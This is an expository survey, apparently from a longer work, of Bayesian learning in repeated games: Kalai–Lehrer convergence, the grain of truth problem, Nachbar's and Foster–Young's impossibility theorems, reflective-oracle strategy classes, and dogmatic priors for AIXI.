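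The second half of the proof deals with beliefs about things that never happen. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players do best together if both cooperate, but each gains in any single round by defecting. Suppose that two patient players both cooperate unconditionally, and each believes that the other would punish a single defection by defecting forever. Each predicts the other's actual play perfectly, and cooperating is a best response to their beliefs. Their strategies are not an equilibrium, because either could gain by defecting without being punished, but neither ever finds this out. Their play is the same as in an equilibrium where both would punish a defection.

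Kalai and Lehrer generalize this step. They change each strategy at histories that play does not reach, so that it matches what the opponent believes. The result is an ε-equilibrium with almost the same play. The construction needs more care with three or more players, because two of them may disagree about what a third would do.

### Weak and strong grains of truth

The theorem takes the players' beliefs as given. Ideally, we would derive them from a class of strategies that the players consider possible, but that class must then also contain best responses to those beliefs. Otherwise, players who optimize will use strategies that their opponents have ruled out.

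Wyeth and colleagues define two versions of this requirement for a class of strategies and a class of games. Both require the strategy class to contain a Bayes-optimal strategy for each player. The weak grain of truth property also requires absolute continuity for every game in the class and every combination of strategies the other players might choose from the class. The strong property requires each player's prior to give some positive weight w to the player's actual subjective environment. The player's beliefs then dominate the truth, since they give every history at least w times its true probability.

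Beliefs can be absolutely continuous with respect to the truth without dominating it. Suppose an opponent tosses a fair coin in every period, and a player is certain that the chance of heads in period t is 1/2 + 1/(4t). The error shrinks fast enough for absolute continuity to hold. But after n tails in a row, the ratio of the believed probability to the true one is the product of the factors 1 − 1/(2t) for t from 1 to n. This product falls towards zero as n grows, so the beliefs don't dominate the truth.

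The weak property is enough for Kalai and Lehrer's theorem, in which the players know the game. Wyeth and colleagues need the strong property when the players must also learn the game.

Any Nash equilibrium gives a trivial class with a grain of truth, in which each player considers only the other's equilibrium strategy possible. The grain of truth problem is to find one large enough to leave the players something to learn.

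### A small class that works

Kalai and Lehrer's own example is a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Let the payoffs be as follows, with the first player's given first.

| | Second cooperates | Second defects |
|---|---|---|
| First cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| First defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

For each whole number t, let g_t be the strategy that cooperates for the first t periods and then defects forever. If either player defects before that, g_t defects from the next period on. Let g_∞ be the strategy that cooperates until the other player defects and then defects forever. Game theorists call such strategies grim triggers.

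Suppose a player is sure that the opponent uses one of these strategies. After any defection, the opponent will defect forever, so the best response is to defect forever too. Before any defection, the player only has to decide when to defect first, if ever. Cooperating for s periods and then defecting is g_s, so the best response is in the class whatever the player's prior.

For example, let δ be 0.9, and suppose the player assigns probability w to the opponent using g_10 and 1 − w to g_∞. Defecting in period 10, one period before g_10 would, earns 5 and then 1 forever, which is worth 14 discounted to period 10. Never defecting first is worth 30 against g_∞ and 11.1 against g_10, or 30 − 18.9w on average. The best response is g_9 if w is above about 0.85 and g_∞ if it is lower.

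If both players are Bayesian and their priors give positive weight to the whole class, Kalai and Lehrer's theorem applies. Leike and colleagues note that the players then either cooperate forever or both eventually defect forever.

Adding tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first period and then copies the opponent's previous move, can break this. MIRI's *New paper* (2016), an announcement of Leike and colleagues' result, considers a player who thinks that the opponent probably always defects but may be playing tit-for-tat. With the payoffs above and probabilities of 90% and 10%, the best plan is to defect in the first period and keep defecting if the opponent defected too. If the opponent cooperated, the player cooperates from then on, accepting one round of retaliation to restore cooperation. This plan is worth 11.93, while no strategy in the enlarged class is worth more than 11.1.

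The plan isn't in the enlarged class, because tit-for-tat never defects first and a grim trigger never returns to cooperation. A small positive weight on the other grim triggers wouldn't change this. One could add the plan to the class, but as MIRI points out, the opponent would then have to allow for it too, and the best response would usually be another strategy outside the class.

### Why the obvious large classes fail

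A natural way to stop this process is to start with every strategy that a program can carry out. There are only countably many programs, so a prior can give each computable strategy positive probability. A player with this prior will learn to predict any computable opponent, but the player's own best response may not be computable.

Matching pennies shows why. Let a win be worth 1 and a loss 0, and suppose some deterministic program s is a best response for the first player, who wants the coins to match. Another program can run s on the history so far and play the opposite. This program is computable, so the first player's prior gives it positive probability. If it is the actual opponent, the first player loses every round and eventually learns to predict this. From then on, the first player expects almost nothing from continuing with s, while tossing a coin would earn 1/2 per round, so s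 is not a best response.

A halting oracle doesn't help, because the enlarged class again contains an opponent that reverses each deterministic strategy.

The class of all strategies, at the other extreme, contains every best response, but it is uncountable. Nachbar (1996), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, shows that no prior over this class lets a player learn to predict every opponent. By the diagonal argument, for any prior, some opposing strategy always plays an action to which the player's forecasts give a probability of at most 1/2. A player with a dominant prior would learn to predict every strategy in the class, so no such prior exists.

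Very simple strategies don't work either. Suppose each player is sure that the other shows heads with the same unknown probability in every period. Each player's best response is to track how often the other has shown heads and act on that, which is a strategy neither player thinks the other could be using. Nachbar compares this to each player being certain of being more sophisticated than the other.

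### Nachbar's theorem

Nachbar showed that these failures have a common cause. Nachbar (2003), in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, which appeared in its final form in 2005, gives the more general version. It considers two players and assigns each a set of strategies, which the opponent regards as possible. Five properties seem desirable:

- Learnability: when both players use strategies from their sets, each player's forecasts of the other's next move become accurate, except perhaps in a vanishing fraction of periods.
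- Caution: if a set contains a strategy, it also contains the versions that relabel its actions, such as one that plays tails whenever the original plays heads.
- Purity: for each randomizing strategy in a set, the set also contains a deterministic one that only takes actions to which the original gives more than some fixed probability ξ.
- Symmetry: if one player's set contains a strategy, the other's contains a counterpart that differs only in the names of the actions.
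- Consistency: for every ε above zero, each player's set contains an ε-best response to that player's beliefs, which stays one after every history that the player thinks possible.

Nachbar treats purity as part of caution. Sets defined by a limit on complexity, such as all strategies that remember only the last ten periods or all strategies that a Turing machine can carry out, satisfy caution, purity and symmetry.

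The theorem is that in many games, no beliefs and sets have all five properties. It holds for sufficiently impatient players if neither has a weakly dominant action, meaning one that is at least as good as any other whatever the opponent does. It holds for any discount factor if each player can guarantee a lower payoff with a single deterministic action than by knowing the opponent's mixed action and responding to it. In matching pennies these payoffs are 0 and 1/2. Rock-paper-scissors, the Battle of the Sexes and many coordination games also meet this condition.

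The proof generalizes the program that reversed s. Nachbar calls strategy B the "evil twin" of strategy A if a player using A who learned to predict B would see that it was better to stop using A. In matching pennies, the evil twin of a deterministic strategy for the first player makes the same calculations and plays the opposite action. In a game where both players win only if their actions differ, the evil twin is an identical copy, because two copies always choose the same action and lose every round.

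Caution and symmetry guarantee that the opponent's set contains an evil twin of every deterministic strategy in the player's own set. Learnability implies that the player would learn to predict the twin, so no deterministic strategy in the player's set can be a best response, or even an ε-best response for small ε.

Purity extends this to strategies that randomize. A player randomizes optimally only between equally good actions, so if a randomizing strategy is a best response, a deterministic strategy that always picks one of those actions is too. For approximate best responses, Nachbar proves that if the randomizing strategy is within ε of optimal after every history, then the deterministic one is within ε/((1 − δ)ξ). With δ = 0.9 and ξ = 0.4, this is 25ε. Since the deterministic strategy falls short of optimal by at least some fixed amount, the randomizing one does too, and consistency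 fails. The 1996 draft had left largely open whether players who both randomized and optimized only approximately could avoid the result.

The impossibility result may not apply to the repeated prisoner's dilemma because defecting is a dominant action, so an impatient player can always defect, whatever it believes. The class of grim triggers also doesn't satisfy the caution condition, because exchanging the two actions in g_5 produces a strategy outside the class, one that defects once and then cooperates forever.

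Nachbar's 1996 draft gives an example in which the players optimize anyway. In matching pennies, suppose each player considers three strategies possible for the opponent: always heads, always tails, and a fair coin toss every period. This set is learnable, but none of the three is a best response, because a player should use what the opponent's first move reveals. One best response for the first player is to repeat the second player's first move forever, and one for the second player is to play the opposite of the first player's first move forever.

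Suppose both players begin with heads. The first player then plays heads forever and the second plays tails forever, so the first player loses every round from round two on. The first player has seen the opponent play both heads and tails, which rules out the two constant strategies, and is now certain that the opponent is tossing a coin. Every action is equally good against a coin, so the first player has no reason to change.

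According to the published abstract of Nachbar (1997), each player in such games will choose a strategy that the opponent was certain they would not play. Nachbar saw this as an obstacle to explaining equilibrium as the necessary result of learning by cautious, rational players. In some equilibria, players both optimize and predict correctly, but their beliefs must already exclude many simple variations on what the opponent does, so much of the coordination has to happen before play begins. The theorem shows only that these conditions can't guarantee that learning succeeds, not that it must fail.

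Nachbar would rather keep consistency and learnability than the other conditions, and suggests that a better theory of belief formation, one that took payoffs into account, might justify less diverse beliefs. Purity may also be open to question. Wyeth and colleagues note that a Bayesian always has a deterministic best response, but it may lie outside the class of strategies the players consider possible. The reflective class, described in the next section, avoids Nachbar's theorem by giving up purity.

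Learnability may also be stronger than necessary. It requires players to learn to predict every strategy in the sets, including ones that no optimizing opponent would use. Norman's *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games* (2022) shows that convergence to equilibrium requires only that players can learn to predict optimal play. This weaker condition is compatible with consistency in many of the games that Nachbar's theorem covers, including coordination games.

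### When players don't know each other's payoffs

Nachbar's theorem assumes restrictions on players' beliefs. Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, proved an impossibility result that holds for all priors and doesn't require players to be Bayesian. It relies instead on uncertainty about payoffs.

In their version of matching pennies, the winner gets about 1 and the loser about −1. Each payoff of each player includes a small random amount, drawn independently before play begins from a continuous distribution between −λ/2 and λ/2, so no exact value has positive probability. The payoffs stay fixed throughout the game. Each player sees only their own payoffs, but both know the distribution. The players optimize exactly, can have any discount factors below 1, and base their forecasts only on the actions they have observed.

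Foster and Young prove that if λ is small enough, then for almost all payoffs, with probability 1, at least one player never learns to predict the other. A player learns to predict if the average squared error of its forecasts goes to zero, which allows occasional bad forecasts. Play also fails to come close to a Nash equilibrium. The theorem covers every finite two-player zero-sum game whose equilibria all give positive probability to every action.

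The argument is short if players care only about the current period, a case for which James Jordan had already shown in 1993 that players cannot learn mixed equilibria. Two players who both predict well can't both be certain of their next moves, by the contradiction in the first section. At least one must therefore randomize, which a rational player does only when exactly indifferent. Suppose the first player's payoffs are 1 + a when both show heads, −1 + b for heads against tails, −1 + c for tails against heads, and 1 + d when both show tails. If the first player forecasts heads with probability q, indifference requires

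q(1 + a) + (1 − q)(−1 + b) = q(−1 + c) + (1 − q)(1 + d).

When q is 1/2, for example, this means a + b = c + d. For given values of b, c and d, only one value of a satisfies the equation, and the probability of drawing that value is zero.

The forecast q depends on the history but not on the first player's payoffs, because the opponent doesn't know those payoffs and can't act on them. There are only countably many finite histories, so only countably many indifference equations could matter, and the probability that any of them holds is still zero. So almost surely neither player ever randomizes, and in every period at least one of them makes a bad forecast.

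Patient players are harder to analyze, because they may settle into a predictable pattern without randomizing, and because whether they are indifferent between actions depends on all future rounds. Foster and Young first show that two players who predict each other well for a long stretch must both randomize throughout it. Each can secure a payoff of about zero by tossing a coin, and the game is almost zero-sum, so if their forecasts are accurate, neither can expect much more than zero. If one were nearly certain to play heads in some round, the other could exceed that limit by winning the round and tossing coins afterwards.

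A player who randomizes for m periods in a row must be indifferent between playing heads in all of them and playing tails in all of them. If m is large enough, raising both of the player's payoffs from heads by the same amount steadily increases the advantage of heads over tails. The player is therefore indifferent for at most one such amount, and that amount again has probability zero.

A corollary covers every finite game. If normally distributed noise is added to the payoffs, there is a positive probability that at least one player never learns to predict the others' behavior, because large perturbations can turn any game into one close to matching pennies.

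Foster and Young conclude that in some situations perfectly rational agents cannot, even in principle, learn to predict each other from their actions alone. This is consistent with Kalai and Lehrer's theorem, because for almost all payoffs at least one player's beliefs violate the theorem's assumption of absolute continuity. The result also doesn't establish anything about any particular game with computable payoffs, since there are only countably many such games and a continuous distribution gives them probability zero.

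The theorem's standard for prediction is demanding because a forecast must match the opponent's intended play, which depends on payoffs the forecaster can't see. A forecast that gives heads a probability of one half may be correct on average over all the opponents who could have produced the same history, even though almost every one of them is certain to play heads or certain to play tails. Nachbar notes that in models with private payoffs, players may still learn the rule that connects an opponent's payoffs to the opponent's strategy. An outside observer may also see regular behaviour. In matching pennies, if both players treat past frequencies as forecasts and respond optimally, the long-run frequencies of heads and tails approach the equilibrium, although neither player learns to predict the other's next move.

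The argument also depends on exact optimization. In Foster and Young's later *Learning, Hypothesis Testing, and Nash Equilibrium* (2003), players hold hypotheses about their opponents' strategies, test them frequently against recent actions, and replace any that fail. Their own strategies only have to be ε-best responses to their current hypotheses. The players can therefore randomize between two actions that are almost equally good, without the exact indifference that has probability zero.

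## A class of strategies that contains its own Bayesian best responses

Players who optimize exactly can learn to predict one another if each starts from a rich class of strategies that contains the players' own best responses. In 2016, Leike and colleagues proposed that the strategies computable with a single reflective oracle form such a class, and Wyeth and colleagues later completed the proof for known repeated games. They show how to list the strategies in the class, how one of these strategies can compute an exact best response, and how to build a prior over the class that itself belongs to the class.

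### Listing the strategies

To forecast an opponent's move, a player with a prior over a class of strategies has to combine what those strategies would do. This requires a program that lists them, but no program can list exactly the computable strategies, because diagonalizing over such a list would produce a computable strategy that is missing from it.

Oracle completion avoids this problem. A program can list all the machines that take a history as input and may consult the oracle, and completion turns each machine into a proper strategy, even those that sometimes fail to halt. These strategies form the reflective class, which contains every computable strategy, including those that randomize.

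We can try to construct a strategy that is missing from this list too. Suppose there are two actions, 0 and 1. In period n, a contrarian strategy asks the oracle whether the nth machine's probability of playing 1 is above or below one half, then plays 0 if the answer is "above" and 1 if it is "below". This strategy is itself on the list, say in position m. In period m it asks about its own move, which makes it the liar machine, so it plays each action with probability one half and there is no contradiction.

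The class is also closed under computation. Kusum proves, for predictors of bit sequences, that anything a program can compute from the forecasts of one member is a member. Because the oracle is random, two estimates of the same probability may differ slightly, so the program in the proof records each estimate and reuses it whenever it needs that number again. For games, closure means that the class contains the relabelled and reversed versions of any strategy in it.

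### Computing an exact best response

Suppose a player knows the game and faces opponents whose action probabilities a machine with the oracle can compute. The value of an action is the expected discounted payoff from taking it and playing as well as possible afterwards, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Such a machine can estimate this value by working backwards through the possible histories up to a planning horizon, taking the best action at the player's own moves and averaging over everything else. Discounting limits the effect of payoffs beyond the horizon. With a discount factor of 0.9, for example, everything after the first 44 periods changes the value by less than 0.01. A longer horizon gives any precision required.

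Estimates can't show that two actions are exactly tied, however precise they are. A machine that keeps refining its estimates until they show a difference will never halt if the actions have equal value. If it stops at some fixed precision, it will sometimes choose the slightly worse action.

The solution is to use the single query from the one-shot games, which identifies the better of two actions and may be answered at random only if they tie. In those games, the machine in the query could simulate each action's consequences once and compare the results. In a long game, one run isn't enough to find the best plan for the future, so the machine estimates each action's value instead. It turns the difference in values into a probability as before and compares that probability with random digits, refining its estimates until the comparison is clear.

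Every environment that a machine with the oracle can compute therefore has an optimal strategy in the reflective class. If the oracle is limit-computable, so is the strategy. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Leike's doctoral thesis, contrasts this with arbitrary semicomputable environments, where optimal strategies are not limit-computable.

### Players who know one another's strategies

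This procedure can be written as a program that takes the code of a game and of the other players' strategies and returns the code of a best response. Several players can therefore use it on each other. Each player's program obtains the code of all the players by the recursion theorem and plays a best response to the others. As in the one-shot games, the programs query the oracle instead of simulating each other endlessly.

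Wyeth and colleagues conclude that every computable multi-player game has a set of mutually optimal strategies in the reflective class. The game can be a single infinitely long interaction with chance events, in which each player sees only part of what happens. This answers, for machines with a shared reflective oracle, the question Nachbar and Zame asked about ordinary Turing machines. Players in the reflective class can find best responses to one another within that class.

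The resulting equilibrium is subgame perfect, meaning that each strategy is optimal after every history, even one that never occurs in play. Ordinary Nash equilibria can depend on empty threats. For example, a firm might stay out of a market because its rival threatens a price war that would ruin them both. If the firm stays out, the rival never has to start the war, so the threat does not reduce its profits. Subgame perfection rules out such threats, because starting the war would not be optimal for the rival once the firm had entered.

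In repeated matching pennies, the only mutually optimal strategy is for each player to toss a fair coin in every period. Other games have several subgame perfect equilibria, and the choice of oracle again affects which one the players reach.

### A prior that belongs to the class

Players who don't know each other's strategies need beliefs about them. The obvious approach is to give each strategy π in the reflective class a positive weight w(π), with the weights adding up to at most 1, and to use the weighted average. For a history h, let π(h) be the product of the probabilities that π gives to the actions its player took in h, and let ha be the same history followed by action a. The average gives h the weight Σ w(π)π(h), and its forecast for a is

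Σ w(π)π(ha) / Σ w(π)π(h).

If the weights add up to exactly 1 and a program can approximate each of them from below, the average is already in the class. The program can raise its approximations until they total 0.99, when each must be within 0.01 of the true weight, and it can reach any precision the same way. A machine with the oracle can then compute the average's forecasts.

Algorithmic information theory usually gives a strategy the weight 2^-K, where K is the length in bits of its shortest description. These weights don't add up to 1, and a program can approximate them only from below, with no way to compute how close the approximation is. As the approximation improves, the numerator and denominator of the forecast both rise by unknown amounts, so their ratio may rise or fall.

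The oracle completes only the output probabilities of machines, so it may not be able to repair this by completing the average. To sample an action, a machine needs lower bounds on each action's probability that rise to the true value, and the ratio doesn't provide them. There may therefore be no machine whose output probabilities are these forecasts.

Wyeth and colleagues solve this with a machine Q that refers to its own completed probabilities. Let ζ be the strategy that results when the oracle completes Q. After a history h, Q works as follows:

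1. Obtain its own code, by the recursion theorem.
2. Use binary search with the oracle to estimate ζ(h), the probability that its own completed version gives to the actions so far.
3. For each action a, approximate Σ w(π)π(ha) from below and divide by ζ(h).
4. Output each action a with the resulting probability. If these probabilities add up to less than 1, run forever with the remaining probability.

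Q can compute the denominator to any precision, so it can now approximate the whole ratio from below and sample from it. ζ(h) depends only on forecasts made after shorter histories, so the definition isn't circular. Q uses its own code only in queries and never runs it.

It remains to show that ζ dominates the class. Completion can only add to Q's output probabilities, so ζ's forecast for a is at least Σ w(π)π(ha)/ζ(h). Multiplying by ζ(h) gives

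ζ(ha) ≥ Σ w(π)π(ha) ≥ w(π)π(ha)

for every strategy π in the class. The same inequality, one step earlier in the history, ensures that Q's output probabilities never add up to more than 1.

Two strategies can illustrate the arithmetic, although with so few one could simply rescale the weights. Let "always heads" have weight 1/2 and a fair coin weight 1/4. In the first period, Q outputs heads with probability 1/2 + 1/8 = 5/8, outputs tails with probability 1/8, and runs forever with probability 1/4. Suppose the oracle splits the remaining 1/4 evenly, so that ζ gives heads probability 3/4 and tails 1/4. For the second period, after one head, the weighted average gives two heads in a row probability 1/2 + 1/16 = 9/16 and heads then tails 1/16. Q divides these by 3/4, the probability ζ gave the first head, so it outputs heads with probability 3/4 and tails with probability 1/12. If the oracle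 again splits the missing 1/6 evenly, ζ gives heads probability 5/6. Its probability for two heads in a row is then 3/4 × 5/6 = 5/8, which is more than the 9/16 that dominance requires.

When the weights add up to less than 1, ζ need not be an exact Bayesian average of the strategies in the class. The convergence proof still holds because it uses only dominance.

### Convergence in known repeated games

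Suppose each player believes that every opponent independently plays ζ. A machine with the oracle can compute the probabilities in the environment this belief implies, so each player has an exact best response in the reflective class. If every player chooses such a response, all their strategies are in the class, and ζ dominates them.

Suppose a player has two opponents, and ζ always assigns their actions at least fractions c₁ and c₂ of their true probabilities. The player's beliefs then assign every history at least c₁c₂ times its true probability. Anything that can happen therefore has positive probability under those beliefs, so absolute continuity holds. This establishes the grain of truth property and satisfies both conditions of Kalai and Lehrer's theorem. So in any repeated game with computable payoffs and perfect monitoring, for every ε above zero, play eventually becomes and stays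 ε-like that of an ε-equilibrium with probability 1. The players can use different weights, since every ζ built in this way dominates the class, but they must all use the same oracle.

If the weights are 2^-K, the bound from the previous section limits the expected number of bad forecasts. An opponent with a 20-bit description has a weight of about one in a million. Against this opponent in a game with two actions, a player can expect to make at most about 690 forecasts that are off by more than 0.1, however long the game lasts.

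Play may look nothing like an equilibrium before it converges. Wyeth and colleagues give the example of a rock-paper-scissors player who has noticed that the opponent usually plays rock. A Bayesian would naturally answer with paper, whereas the equilibrium strategy plays each action a third of the time. Wyeth and colleagues see no convincing reason for a player with a private strategy to begin at any particular equilibrium.

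The closure of the class also helps against some opponents outside it. Kusum considers a sequence in which every even bit repeats the bit before it, while the odd bits may follow no computable rule. The proof compares the dominant predictor with a hypothesis that predicts the even bits by the rule and copies the predictor's forecasts for the odd bits. This hypothesis is in the class and can outperform the predictor only on the even bits. If the predictor always assigns the observed bits at least 2^-20 times the probability that the hypothesis assigns them, it gives the correct even bit a probability below 0.9 at most 131 times. Kusum's result is about predicting sequences and doesn't show that play against such an opponent approaches an equilibrium.

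### How exact optimizers come to randomize

A Bayesian player always has a deterministic best response, yet in matching pennies these players end up randomizing. If they care only about the current period and show heads with probabilities p and q, their possible gains from switching to their best actions add up to |p − 1/2| + |q − 1/2|. In an ε-equilibrium neither can gain more than ε, so the theorem requires p and q to both be within 2ε of one half.

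A player built as above randomizes only when its two actions are exactly tied. The convergence theorem therefore implies that in matching pennies, after some point, both players face an exact tie in every period.

This would be an incredible coincidence if each player's forecast were independent of how the other resolves ties. But player 1's forecast is partly a forecast of player 2's actual strategy, which consults the oracle. Suppose player 1 gives that strategy a probability of w, and the rest of player 1's beliefs give heads an average probability of r, which we hold fixed. If player 2 actually shows heads with probability x, player 1's forecast is

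wx + (1 − w)r.

With w = 0.9 and r = 0.6, this equals one half when x is about 0.489. If player 2 is also tied, the oracle can make player 2 show heads with exactly that probability.

If each player gives the other's actual strategy a probability above one half, no other outcome is consistent. Suppose player 1's forecast for heads were above one half. Player 1 would then always show heads. Player 2 would consider heads more likely than tails and always show tails. Player 1's forecast would then be (1 − w)r, which is below one half, a contradiction. A forecast below one half leads to a similar contradiction.

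Early in the game w may be much smaller. With w = 0.3 and r = 0.9, player 1's forecast is at least 0.63 whatever player 2 does, so player 1 definitely shows heads. The players can therefore begin with definite choices and start to randomize once they have learned enough about each other.

Deterministic best responses still exist, such as "play heads whenever the actions are tied", but Leike and colleagues note that a machine with the oracle typically can't compute them. The machine would have to recognize exact ties, which the oracle never reveals. A player who used such a strategy might be outside the class, and then the opponents' beliefs need not contain a grain of truth.

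### What the 2016 paper left unfinished

Leike and colleagues defined a reflective class of environments, where an environment is everything one player faces, including the opponents. They built a dominant mixture that belongs to this class, using the same kind of self-reference as Q, and proved that the Bayes-optimal strategy for it can be computed with the oracle. The class includes games against other Bayesian players of the same kind, so each player's prior contains a grain of truth.

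They then wrote that convergence in known repeated games follows immediately from Kalai and Lehrer's theorem. But that theorem is about players who know the game and have independent beliefs about each opponent's strategy. Wyeth and colleagues, two of whom were among the 2016 paper's three authors, point out that the 2016 paper did not construct the required class of strategies or prove that the theorem's conditions hold. That paper was mainly about games the players don't know, so it concentrated on a different kind of strategy. The later paper supplies the class of strategies, the machine Q and the missing argument.

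It also corrects the 2016 paper's claim that convergence depends on every player knowing that all the others are Bayesian. The proof requires the players to be Bayesian, but they don't have to know that the others are, because their prior covers the whole class, including strategies that don't optimize. A player also has no use for information about the others' payoffs, since it doesn't assume that the others are pursuing them.

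The 2016 paper also overstated the conclusion by saying that each player's strategy eventually becomes an ε-best response. Kalai and Lehrer's theorem guarantees only that play looks like that of an ε-equilibrium. This can happen even when the players' strategies are not best responses to each other, as the prisoner's dilemma in the previous section showed. The later paper uses the weaker conclusion.

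The paper has one erratum, which removes a mistaken reference to oracle access from an appendix proof about ordinary machines. This correction does not affect the convergence result.

### The reply to Nachbar

Nachbar's theorem rules out combining learnability, caution, purity, symmetry and consistency in games such as matching pennies. The reflective class has all of these properties except purity. Players learn to predict every strategy in it because ζ dominates them all. Closure under computation gives caution and symmetry, and the exact best responses give consistency.

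The contrarian strategy from the beginning of this section proves that purity fails. Purity would require some deterministic strategy in the class to take only actions to which the contrarian gives more than a fixed positive probability. But every deterministic strategy in the class is on the list at some position t. In period t the contrarian queries the oracle about that strategy, gets a definite answer and plays the opposite, so it gives probability zero to the action the deterministic strategy takes. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* already gives this argument for the class of environments.

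Ordinary computable strategies do satisfy purity. A program can estimate each action's probability to within 0.05 and pick the action with the higher estimate. The estimates are the same every time, so the resulting strategy is deterministic. With a reflective oracle, the estimates themselves may be random. If an action's probability is exactly one half, a binary search may end slightly above or slightly below it, and the program's choice depends on which. Changing the thresholds causes the same problem for other strategies, and the contrarian shows that no method works for all of them.

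Nachbar's argument implies that purity also fails for the players' own best responses, so the reason for dismissing the impossibility theorem is not limited to one odd strategy. Because the class contains evil twins, none of its deterministic strategies can be a best response in matching pennies. The players must therefore use randomized strategies that no deterministic strategy in the class can replace.

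This does restrict what the players can believe, since each rules out from the start any opponent who always breaks ties in a way that machines with the oracle can't compute. Nachbar worried about beliefs that exclude simple variations on an opponent's strategy, and "play heads when indifferent" sounds like one. But the restriction here follows from what those machines can compute, and it applies equally to every player.

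### The reply to Foster and Young

In Foster and Young's theorem, each payoff includes a random real number, and the players are almost surely never exactly indifferent when they would need to be. Wyeth and colleagues give two replies.

The reflective class is countable, so it can't accommodate arbitrary real payoffs. With probability 1, no machine with a given oracle can compute a payoff drawn from a continuous distribution. A player with such payoffs may therefore have best responses outside the class, and the convergence theorem doesn't apply.

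However, Wyeth and colleagues also say that assuming computable payoffs loses no significant generality. Computable payoffs can approximate any real payoff as closely as we like, but Foster and Young's result holds for almost all real payoffs, so it matters what happens as the approximation improves.

Suppose the payoffs are random multiples of one millionth. Every possible draw is computable, so the players converge whatever the draw. Early forecasts may be right on average but wrong about the actual opponent, and the players gradually learn from these errors which strategy the opponent is using. An extra 20 bits of detail in an opponent's payoffs adds about 20 bits to the description of its strategy and about 690 to the bound on bad forecasts. The bound is finite for any computable payoff, but it grows without limit as the payoffs become more detailed. A random real number has infinitely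 many random digits, so no finite bound of this kind applies, and the two theorems are consistent.

The second reply is that Foster and Young's argument can't work in this setting. The mixture includes machines that sometimes fail to halt, and the oracle determines how to complete them. According to Wyeth and colleagues, this gives the oracle enough influence over the forecasts to make the values of two actions exactly equal.

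Whether this works depends on whether the oracle or the payoffs come first. If we fix the oracle and the players' priors before drawing the payoffs, the forecasts don't depend on the draw, so the oracle's influence doesn't help. Foster and Young's argument then still applies, at least to players who care only about the current period, and exact indifference has probability zero.

The second reply is to draw the payoffs first and then choose an oracle that suits them. Fallenstein and colleagues' existence theorem lets us fix the oracle's answers about a machine that never halts, and those answers can encode the digits of the payoffs. Strategies that depend on the exact payoffs are then in the reflective class, and the convergence proof applies. But the players' forecasts now come from an oracle chosen using everyone's payoffs, and Foster and Young assume that forecasts can't depend on this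 information. The second reply therefore changes their problem without solving it, so only the first reply works for random real payoffs.

For computable payoffs, the oracle produces exact ties without needing machines that fail to halt. In the earlier example, player 2's strategy always halts, and the tie depends only on the oracle's freedom to randomize player 2's choice. But player 2 has no reason of its own to show heads with probability 0.489. Its program establishes only that either action is optimal, and the oracle then supplies the probability, which depends on player 1's beliefs. The players learn about each other from experience, but they rely on the shared oracle to randomize in exactly the proportions that keep their beliefs consistent.

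## What happens when the players do not know the game

Players who know the game need to learn only their opponents' strategies. In repeated games, such players eventually play almost as they would in an equilibrium if they are Bayesian and in the reflective class. Players who don't know the game must also learn what their own actions lead to. Each sees only its own actions, observations and rewards (the reinforcement learning term for payoffs), so its prior covers whole environments, not just strategies.

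The prior that Leike and colleagues built over the reflective class of environments contains a grain of truth. A player with this prior learns to predict what follows from the actions it takes, but it may learn nothing about the actions it avoids. If it wrongly believes that some action would be disastrous, it has no reason to try that action and never discovers the mistake.

### Dogmatic priors

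In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) study AIXI, an idealized Bayesian agent whose prior gives positive weight to every computable environment. For any computable strategy π, they construct such a prior that makes AIXI follow π as long as it expects more than a small amount ε of reward from doing so. They call this prior dogmatic because the agent conforms to π, as if to an ideology, for fear of being punished if it deviates.

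The construction starts with an ordinary mixture of environments, ξ, and adds another environment, ν. As long as the agent follows the policy π, ν produces observations and rewards with the same probabilities as ξ. Once the agent deviates from π, ν gives a reward of 0 forever. The dogmatic prior weights ν and ξ in the ratio 1 to ε.

Rewards and values both lie between 0 and 1. Suppose ε is 0.1, so the agent gives ν probability 10/11 and ξ probability 1/11. These probabilities never change while the agent follows π, because everything it sees is equally likely under both. Deviating earns nothing under ν and at most 1 under ξ, so its expected value is at most 1/11, or about 0.09. If the expected value of π under ξ is more than 0.1, following π is the only optimal action.

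The strategy π can be bad. In a task that gives a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted bit, a dogmatic prior can keep AIXI following a strategy that predicts only a third of the bits correctly, which is worse than random guessing.

### Two players stuck in a pattern

Leike and colleagues apply this construction to two players in repeated matching pennies who don't know what game they are playing or even that they have an opponent. The first player, who wins when the coins match, repeats the pattern heads, heads, tails (ααβ in the paper's notation). The second always shows heads. The coins match in two periods out of three, so the first player's average payoff is 2/3 and the second's is 1/3.

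Either player could win every period, the first by always showing heads and the second by repeating tails, tails, heads. But suitable dogmatic priors make each of them keep to its pattern forever. With a discount factor of 0.9, the second player's strategy has a value between about 0.30 and 0.37, depending on the point in the pattern, and the first player's has a value of at least 0.63. The players' forecasts converge to these values, so each always expects more than some fixed positive amount from continuing its pattern. If ε is smaller than that amount, neither player ever deviates.

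Both priors still contain a grain of truth, because each gives positive weight to the ordinary mixture ξ, which includes the actual environment. Both players also come to predict their own rewards correctly, and are wrong only about what would happen if they deviated.

Kalai and Lehrer's cooperating players also held false beliefs of this kind, but their play still matched an equilibrium in which the punishment they feared would be carried out. In matching pennies, a player who tosses a coin wins half the time whatever the other does, so no opponent could carry out the punishment that these players fear, and no equilibrium leaves the second player with only 1/3. Players who know the game can't hold such a belief, because their priors are only over each other's strategies and they know they can toss a coin.

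### Why a better prior is not enough

Leike and Hutter regard dogmatic priors as unnatural, but choosing a more reasonable prior does not solve the problem. Every Bayesian agent whose prior covers all computable environments fails to learn optimal behaviour in some of them. This result is due to Laurent Orseau, and *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* gives a proof.

In one environment, an agent can take an action that gives a reward of 1/2 in every period or start a detour that gives no reward. The detours get longer over time, so taking one is eventually worth almost nothing. A Bayesian agent learns to predict the value of its own behaviour, so it eventually stops taking detours. A second environment is identical until some time after the agent has stopped, when the detour begins to lead to a reward of 1 in every period. The agent's experience is the same in both environments,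 so it keeps collecting 1/2 and never discovers that it could have had twice as much. Orseau calls this the "good enough effect".

Exploring gives up reward now for an uncertain gain later. A Bayesian agent with discounted rewards stops exploring when the expected gain is smaller than the expected loss, so stopping is not a mistake by its own standards. To guarantee that players learn to act well in every environment, we need a strategy that explores more than a Bayesian would.

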